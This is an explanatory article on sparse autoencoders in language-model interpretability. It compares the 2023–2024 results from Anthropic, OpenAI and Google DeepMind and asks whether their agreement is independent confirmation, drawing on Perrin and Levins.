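# Convergent sparse autoencoder results at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: independent confirmation or shared method?

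## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its success is measured

Sparse autoencoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few active units in a very large set. Researchers hope each unit will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a script, a landmark or a kind of mistake in computer code. Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, three leading developers of language models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published work in which SAEs produced units of this sort.

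Agreement among three competitors looks like good evidence that the units are real. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the teams had in common in what they built, what they assumed, and how they measured whether it worked.

### Activations and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. A list of *n* numbers also marks a point in *n*-dimensional space, and interpretability researchers mostly think of activations as points.

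Much SAE work concentrates on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the list of numbers the model first assigned to the token and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, while the stream itself does no processing. The stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries, with hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The paper estimates that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

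A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with a single output. Few neurons respond to only one recognisable thing, so researchers can't explain a whole network by listing what each neuron responds to. Anthropic's first long report on SAEs, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

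OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from the same year, used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and far smaller model, and then to grade the explanations. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in three hundred, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning to explain, because one could rotate all the coordinates, adjust the layers to match, and have a model that behaves identically.

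### Two hypotheses

SAEs grew out of two ideas about where the meaning might be instead. Under the first, the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. How far an activation extends along the direction for sarcasm, for example, would measure how strongly that concept is present at a given token. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The concepts may be complicated functions of the text, since the hypothesis only requires that the network store them in a simple way.

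A feature is a concept that the model represents in this way. Anthropic's papers also call the units of an SAE "features", which is unfortunate because it is disputed whether these units match the model's features. The neutral word for an SAE's unit is "latent".

According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is on, others appear to be slightly on as well. Interference stays small if each feature is rare, since rare features seldom occur together, and the non-linear steps in a network can filter out faint noise.

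Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one tiny network to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, even though they interfered with one another. This shows that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in large language models. They thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and later evidence has complicated the question. They also had trouble defining "feature", and considered three working definitions while warning against settling on any of them too early.

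Muddled neurons don't prove superposition, because a neuron can be muddled for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three options the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The muddled neuron gives a lower loss, even though the example involves no superposition.

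If both hypotheses do hold, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover that list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's follow-up on a commercial model, describes dictionary learning as the natural approach if "one believes these hypotheses". Dictionary learning is an established family of methods for breaking data down into sums of a few elements from a large learned set, called the dictionary.

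Recovering a long list of numbers (how strongly each feature is on) from a shorter one (the activation) is possible only by assuming that nearly all the entries in the long list are zero. Even then, an exact solution is impractical for all but small problems. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and chose the SAE, a cruder approximation, partly because it can handle enormous datasets. Their other reason was that a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE resembles one of the model's own layers and should be about as powerful.

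Google DeepMind's researchers relied on the theory a little less. Superposition motivated *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) add in a footnote that the method would be useful even if the hypothesis were false. A faithful, sparse and readable breakdown of activations would still be worth having.

### The standard design

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes the activity of every latent. The decoder assigns each latent a fixed direction in activation space, multiplies each direction by its latent's activity, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*:

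z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and z is the list of latent activities. The columns of D are the latents' directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent is either off, at exactly zero, or on, at some positive strength. There are usually many more latents than numbers in *x*. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

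Training adjusts the weights and offsets, over billions of activations in that case, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activities multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. They would rather penalise the *number* of active latents, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so they use total activity instead. They also have to control the length of the direction vectors, commonly by fixing it at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

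The autoencoder is trained without human labels. After training, someone looks at the passages on which a latent fires, meaning its activity is above zero, and proposes what the latent is about.

Each lab modified this design but still rebuilt activations from a few learned directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the main OpenAI paper, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest activities on each token, which lets researchers set the sparsity directly. The DeepMind team split the encoder into one part that selects which latents are on and another that estimates how strongly. Anthropic's 2024 version let the directions vary in length and multiplied each activity in the penalty by the length of its direction.

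### A worked example

In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, (1.3, 1.5), and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Here λ is 0.1 and the offset b is zero.

One option is to use only the third latent, at strength 2. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), off by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which makes the loss 0.22. Another option is to use the first latent at 1.3 and the second at 1.5. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Training favours the first option, which is sparser but slightly inaccurate, because its loss is lower.

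The encoder can produce such an answer. If its weights for each latent match that latent's direction, the raw sums are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. Offsets of −1.5 lower the first two to −0.2 and 0, ReLU changes the −0.2 to 0, and only the third latent stays active, at nearly 2.

The example also has a flaw that real SAEs share. The best fit along the third direction is 1.98, but lower activity means a lower penalty, so the loss for that latent on its own is lowest at 1.93. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this effect shrinkage, and they split the encoder largely to remove it. Because the penalty applies to total activity, the sparsest solution does not always have the lowest loss. The lowest possible loss with these three latents (about 0.202) comes from setting the third to 1.84 and the first to 0.14.

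In real training, the SAE also learns the directions, using a great many activations at once, so a direction survives only if it helps shorten the description of many of them. But the arithmetic is the same whether or not the language model has a concept at (0.6, 0.8). The third latent is selected because it gives a short description of a pair of numbers. The loss cannot be used to test the assumption that short descriptions pick out the concepts a model really works with.

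### The measures

**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example, it is 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1 million to 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300 in all of them.

**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates it as one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. An SAE that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The OpenAI team reports the complement, which is the error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average.

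**Dead latents** are latents that never fire over some large sample of text. The cut-off is a convention, which Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both set at 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste capacity, so an SAE with many of them is effectively smaller than its stated size. In the 4,096-latent SAE from 2023, 168 latents never fired in 100 million examples.

**Loss recovered** concerns the language model's behaviour. Researchers run the model on ordinary text and, at the layer in question, replace each activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Then they see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. As a yardstick they also run it with the activations set to zero. If L(model), L(SAE) and L(zero) are the model's average prediction losses when it runs untouched, with the reconstruction and with zeros, then

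loss recovered = 1 − (L(SAE) − L(model)) / (L(zero) − L(model))

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.00, zeros raise it to 5.00, and the SAE raises it to 3.42. The SAE adds 0.42 to the loss where zeros add 2.00, so it has recovered 79%. The 4,096-latent SAE actually scored 79%, and a version with 131,072 latents reached 94.5%. Gao and colleagues point out that high scores are easier to get in the residual stream, where zeros raise the loss enormously.

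**The automated interpretability score** is meant to measure whether a latent makes sense to a reader, without a human having to read everything. It comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2's neurons, which the news site The Decoder described in three steps. First, GPT-4 reads text on which a neuron fires and writes an explanation of the neuron. It then uses the explanation to simulate how the neuron would fire. The last step compares the simulation with the neuron's actual firing.

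Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to latents, using Anthropic's model Claude to write the explanations. Claude then predicted each latent's activity on 540 tokens of unseen text from its explanation alone, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later test suite, uses a task that is easier to grade. A judge receives a mixture of passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and is scored on how accurately it picks out the ones that activate it. An "interpretability score" of 0.8 can therefore be a rank correlation in one paper and an accuracy in another. Some versions of the test can also score vague explanations too highly.

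### No answer key

None of these measures compares latents with a real language model's features, because nobody has a list of those features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, writes that SAEs are harder to evaluate than most machine-learning systems because the "true features" are unknown and the field has to rely on stand-ins.

Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single trustworthy number for judging an SAE. They found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several measurements and their own impression of whether the latents looked interpretable. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues listed "Inability to Evaluate" among the limitations of their work. They could not say how to trade reconstruction error against sparsity, or how to tell whether they had done so well. Good scores on both also don't guarantee that an SAE is informative.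 Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still reveal nothing about the model.

Researchers can check an SAE against known directions by training it on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions packed into 768 dimensions, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents with those directions. None of the designs they tried recovered the directions perfectly, even though they had built the data to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Such a test can expose a bad SAE, but it can't show which features are inside Claude or GPT-4, or whether "features" is the right description of what is inside them. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic on that last question.

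When there is no known correct set of latents to compare against, the next best check is whether other researchers get the same result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each trained SAEs on their own language models, and each reported latents that people could interpret. The question is what their agreement shows.

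## What the three labs reported in 2023 and 2024

The three labs' reports appeared within ten months. Anthropic published a study of a very small language model in October 2023 and one of a commercial model in May 2024. OpenAI followed in June with an SAE trained on GPT-4. Google DeepMind published new SAE designs in April and July, and publicly released hundreds of trained SAEs at the end of July.

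### Anthropic: one layer, then Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". They first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Standard dictionary learning was prone to overfitting, or fitting the quirks of the training sample. So they turned to SAEs and trained them on 8 billion activations, in sizes from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072.

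Anthropic's 2023 paper "Towards Monosemanticity" reported that more training data made the latents look sharper, and that periodically resetting the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations the SAE reconstructed badly could revive them. The paper examined a few latents closely to prove that readable latents with specific effects exist, and used broader measurements to argue that the typical latent is readable too. But the one-layer model it studied captures little about the world, and many of the latents did things like predict biology nouns after "the" in a biology text. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a large model.

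Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and reported the results on 21 May 2024. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there and partly because the stream is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training took less compute. Their three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

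They then checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. They took a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE and calculated each latent's correlation with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also ran the automated interpretability test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model. The latents scored significantly better on average.

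The random sampling makes this stronger evidence than a set of hand-picked examples. But neurons are a weak baseline. OpenAI had already found that only about one in three hundred neurons in GPT-2 got a good explanation, so a method could easily outperform neurons and still produce many latents that are hard to interpret.

Templeton and colleagues looked closely at four latents with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations of each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations fitted the proposed meanings very well, while weaker ones fitted less well. The bridge latent, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. It also fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though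 the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present.

The best-known result came from steering, which means holding a latent's activity at a chosen value while the model runs. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on mistakes in computer code, including a misspelled variable name, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Holding it at three times its maximum made Claude invent an error message for correct code. When Claude was given faulty code and the latent was held at minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

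These experiments show that the directions' effects match their labels. They also push the model well outside its normal range, since no latent ordinarily reaches ten times its maximum or goes below zero. A smaller experiment stayed closer to normal operation, using the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The researchers switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how far each change moved the model from "sad" towards "happy". The two largest effects came from a latent for wanting to be alone and a latent for sadness.

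The collection of latents was far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. Extrapolating from this pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents. Finding all the features in every layer would take far more computing power than training Claude had. Size also changed how an SAE divided up a subject. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

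Some latents concerned deception, flattery, biological weapons and other dangers. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, because a model may represent lying without lying. In the "Inability to Evaluate" passage, they added that they could study questions about lowering an SAE's loss scientifically, but that it was "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". For example, they tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the numerical measures but made the latents less readable, and they didn't know why.

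### Shrinkage and three ways around it

Both Anthropic studies used the L1 penalty, and Templeton and colleagues believed that the resulting shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 trying to eliminate this shrinkage.

A short calculation shows which activities suffer most. Suppose that one latent is active, that its direction has length 1, and that an activity of *a* would give the best fit. If the SAE uses activity *z* instead, the part of the loss that depends on *z* is

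(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The penalty therefore removes the same amount from strong and weak activities alike. With λ at 0.1, an ideal activity of 2 falls to 1.95, a loss of 2.5%, while an ideal activity of 0.2 falls to 0.15, a loss of a quarter. Researchers who want a sparser SAE have to raise λ, which makes the shrinkage worse.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether scaling the activations back up after training would correct the shrinkage. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their April 2024 preprint, they froze the directions of a trained standard SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the standard SAE and their own design. The L1 penalty had apparently also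 led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling could not repair.

Their Gated SAE splits the encoder because the penalty is needed for choosing latents but distorts the estimates of their strength. Each job gets its own calculation:

g = E(x − b) + c

m = ReLU(s · E(x − b) + c′)

A latent is on if its value in *g* is above zero, and its activity is then its value in *m*. Both calculations use the weights E, but *s* (a positive scale for each latent) and the offsets *c* and *c′* are learned separately. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive values in *g*, so it no longer pushes down the activities used in the reconstruction.

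The on-or-off decision, like a count of active latents, has no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss that penalizes poor reconstruction from the positive values in *g* alone. They used a frozen copy of the decoder for this term so that the shrunken values couldn't distort the decoder's directions. Performance fell when they unfroze it.

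Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK rule, which they took from earlier work on autoencoders, has four steps:

1. Subtract the offset *b* from the activation and multiply by the encoder weights, which gives one raw number per latent.
2. Keep the *k* largest numbers.
3. Set all the others to zero.
4. Multiply the surviving latents' directions by their activities, add them up, and add *b* back.

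The loss is only the squared reconstruction error. In the worked example with three latents, the raw values were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With *k* set to 1, the SAE keeps the third latent at 1.98, the best-fitting value, whereas the loss with the L1 penalty was lowest at 1.93.

To check that TopK had removed shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, fixed which latents were on for each token, and searched for better activation values. The better values tended to be higher than the originals in the ReLU SAEs, as expected with shrinkage, but were not consistently higher or lower in the TopK SAEs. The drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly *k* latents for every token, however simple or complicated, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

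DeepMind's second design, the JumpReLU SAE, lets the number of active latents vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold. A raw value below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can't do this. In the worked example, an offset of −1.5 silenced a latent with a raw value of 1.3, but the same offset would cut a genuine activity of 1.8 to 0.3. A threshold of 1.5 silences the first and leaves the second at 1.8.

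The JumpReLU loss also penalises the thing that researchers wanted to limit all along, the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents above their thresholds)

In the worked example, again with λ at 0.1, using the third latent alone at 1.98 gives an error of about 0.02 and a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 0.12. Any solution with two latents has a total of at least 0.2, so penalizing the count removes the advantage that the L1 penalty gave to adding a trace of the first latent.

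The count of active features still has zero gradient on any single token. Its average over many tokens does change with the threshold, however, because a small rise switches off the few activations just above it. Switching one off lowers the penalty by λ but raises the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from the activations within a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold goes up if those activations reduce the error by less than λ on average, and down if they reduce it by more.

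Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all achieved lower error for a given number of active latents, the measure on which the labs were competing. Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs to recover the same loss at many of the places in the models that the DeepMind team tested. The team gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to offset the extra compute needed to train Gated ones. OpenAI found that TopK SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as Gated SAEs but preserved the language model's predictions better. JumpReLU SAEs then matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B.

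The last of these gains was small. The team's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, called the design "(narrowly) state of the art", and the paper called it a mild improvement. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents.

### OpenAI: scaling up to GPT-4

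Gao and colleagues published their work on 6 June 2024. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They used a context length of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

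Gao and colleagues' most obvious practical success was reducing the number of dead latents. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the latents died in some of their tests. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, which left about 15 million working latents, more than Anthropic got from an SAE twice the size.

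They also found scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how error falls as training gets bigger. If C is the computing power spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took, the best achievable error was close to

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where an error of 1 means doing no better than guessing the average activation. The second term shrinks as C grows, but the 0.09 remains. On this fit, about 9% of the variation in GPT-4's activations would stay out of reach however large the SAE became. The researchers hadn't expected such a floor. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure of some other kind. They also found that larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

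Smooth curves like this one make training predictable, but they describe reconstruction, which Gao and colleagues did not regard as the real aim. They proposed four measures of quality.

OpenAI's first measure was the effect on the language model's predictions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI preferred this comparison to the "loss recovered" metric.

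The second measure tested whether an SAE finds concepts that people would expect a language model to have. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result. A good result means that a single latent tracks the concept, although the SAE never saw a label. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

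For the third measure, Gao and colleagues looked for simple explanations that were neither too broad nor too narrow. An earlier OpenAI study had described a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" scored highly even though it was far too broad. To catch such errors with little compute, Gao and colleagues used a program that explains each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. The patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the activity for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false alarms.

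They then ran GPT-2 small using only the activity that these patterns predicted. At best, it outperformed a model that predicts each token from the previous one. Most of what the SAE had captured was still unexplained, though this may be due as much to the crudeness of the patterns as to the latents.

The fourth measure, ablation sparsity, concerns what a latent does. If a latent is a natural unit of the model's computation, switching it off might be expected to change a few predictions a lot and leave most of them alone. Gao and colleagues switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, across 16 positions in the text. For a list of N changes v₁ to v_N, they calculated

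(|v₁| + … + |v_N|)² / (N × (v₁² + … + v_N²))

The spread of an effect is measured from 1/N, if only one of the N scores changes, to 1, if all N change equally. The figure was 10–14% for latents and 60% for raw channels, which is only slightly better than the 64% expected of random numbers. The latents' effects were more concentrated, but the raw channels they were compared with were close to noise. The figures also come from GPT-2 small rather than GPT-4.

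Larger SAEs generally did better on all four measures. Letting more latents be active on each token improved the classification and ablation results but made latents harder to explain with token patterns, so the best level of sparsity depended on the measure.

Gao and colleagues also qualified the claim of readability, writing that a large fraction of the random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". Random activations matter because a latent's strongest activations may all concern one subject while its ordinary activations are a mixture, which someone who looked only at the top examples would miss. The researchers believed that better techniques and larger SAEs might solve the problem.

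### Google DeepMind: blind ratings and an open collection

DeepMind's team put more work into human judgement. For the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters 150 latents from SAEs trained on the open research model Pythia-2.8B and 192 from SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing whether each came from a Gated or a standard SAE, and answered yes (2), maybe (1) or no (0) to whether it was interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 0.26. A further test did not find a significant difference (p = 0.06), and the team concluded that the two kinds were about equally interpretable.

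In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the exercise with five raters and 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and again found similar ratings for all the designs. Blinding kept the raters from favouring their own team's design, but it could not correct for a general readiness to see meaning in latents, because every item they rated came from a trained SAE. In the Gated study, every rater was an author or a colleague of one.

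In the JumpReLU paper's automated test, Google's model Gemini Flash explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predicted their activity from the explanations. The paper included one control, an SAE with random, untrained weights, which scored much worse than the trained SAEs on the same test but clearly above zero. The test was easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, although it could no longer see the activity values.

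The Gated SAE team wrote that readability might correlate only weakly with finding the causally meaningful directions in a model, or with usefulness in practical tasks. Three months later, the JumpReLU team described the science of evaluating SAEs as "still in its infancy".

DeepMind's largest contribution was Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a comprehensive public set of SAEs for AI safety researchers, announced on 31 July. Until then, outside researchers had mostly been limited to SAEs on small models, because they had no open access to Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 and training a large set of SAEs was expensive. In the accompanying technical report, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than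 2,000 SAEs. They cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion version. Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and the whole project used over 20% of the computing power used for GPT-3. A successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers the Gemma 3 models.

Lieberum and colleagues presented this as a tool for future research. They said researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Their list of open problems includes whether SAEs "really find the 'true' concepts in a model" and whether they can improve performance on real tasks against fair baselines.

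### What the labs agreed on

All three labs found that SAEs can be scaled up to large language models, and that many of the resulting latents make sense to people. Neither finding depended on a particular design. Readable latents appeared in SAEs with an L1 penalty, a gate, a fixed number of active latents or a learned threshold, in models from three companies and at various depths. By mid-2024 it was no longer reasonable to doubt, as it had been a year earlier, that SAEs would produce such results outside toy models.

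None of the labs had shown that latents are the units a language model computes with. Steering comes closest, since a direction with no connection to the model's computation would be unlikely to make Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. But a direction can have the expected effect without being one of the model's own units. It might combine several of them, or cover part of one. This is a practical worry because the SAEs had one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco. At most one of those numbers can be right, and nothing in the SAEs' training determines which, if any, is.

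The labs also hadn't shown that latents are *useful*, meaning that they do some practical job better than existing methods. Anthropic made a small comparison with probes built from a few examples, and said it remained to be seen whether the advantage it found would matter in practice. Most other comparisons were between SAEs. Gated SAEs beat standard ones, TopK beat or equalled Gated, and JumpReLU equalled or beat both. These comparisons can identify the best SAE, but they can't show whether all SAEs share a fault. Comparisons with something other than a trained SAE mostly used neurons, raw channels or random weights, which are all easy to beat.

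| Work | What it claimed | What it compared against | What it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | Latents are easier to interpret than neurons, and the typical latent is readable | The model's own neurons | No satisfactory measure of success; no position on whether models are really made of features |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | The method works on a large commercial model, and steering has the effects that the labels predict | Random neurons; probes, in a few cases | Many features missing; no principled way to evaluate SAEs; no rigorous comparison with other steering methods |
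| OpenAI, GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | TopK SAEs scale predictably with few dead latents, and larger ones are generally better | Other SAE designs; raw channels | Many activations not adequately monosemantic; more work needed on which measures matter for applications |
| Google DeepMind, Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Equal fidelity with about half the active latents, and similar readability | Standard SAEs with 50% more latents | Readability may say little about causal meaning or usefulness |
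| Google DeepMind, JumpReLU SAEs (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Fidelity as good as or better than Gated and TopK, and similar readability | Gated and TopK SAEs; an untrained SAE | Full results for one model only; unclear whether the measures track usefulness |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | An open collection covering every layer of two models | SAEs of different sizes and sparsity | No agreed measure of quality; unknown whether latents are the model's true concepts |

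## When agreement between research teams counts as confirmation

Agreement between teams supports a hypothesis only if the teams would probably have disagreed or failed had the hypothesis been false. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all found latents that people could interpret. If sparse autoencoders would produce such latents whether or not the latents matched a model's features, the second and third labs' results add little evidence to the first lab's. Philosophers of science study this problem as robustness analysis, which means checking whether different methods give the same result.

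### Thirteen routes to one number

The standard example of agreement counting as confirmation comes from physics. At the start of the twentieth century, scientists still argued about whether atoms existed. Jean Perrin made the case for them with Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in about 18 grams of water. Coko's *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories* describes how Perrin drew on thirteen experimental procedures for finding it. Three were his own and used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He measured how the particles spread out by height, how far they drifted and how far they rotated. Other procedures started from the behaviour of gases or the blue of the sky. The procedures gave similar answers, which would be very unlikely if molecules did not exist.

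Coko points out that some of these procedures had separate histories as well as separate theories behind them. Their results also agreed numerically. Nineteenth-century scientists had often argued for molecules from the general character of Brownian motion, but the matching numbers played a crucial part in convincing Perrin's contemporaries. The SAE labs had no such number to compare. They agreed that people can make sense of many latents, which is a much looser result and so easier to reach by mistake.

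### Independent lies

The phrase most often quoted about robustness, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," comes from Levins (1966), *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. A faithful model of an animal population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore use models they know are false in places, and can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any of them.

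Levins's own example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One model allowed only distinct habitats and another allowed a continuous range, and both supported the claim. But Levins noticed that both models calculated the best possible population and ignored genetics, so he checked the claim again without that shared approach, in a model with one gene in two variants.

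He also described an unreliable agreement between two models of population growth. Both imply that a higher rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. But in both, the parameter for the rate of increase also speeds up the crash when the population gets too large, an effect nobody had intended. Adding outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result.

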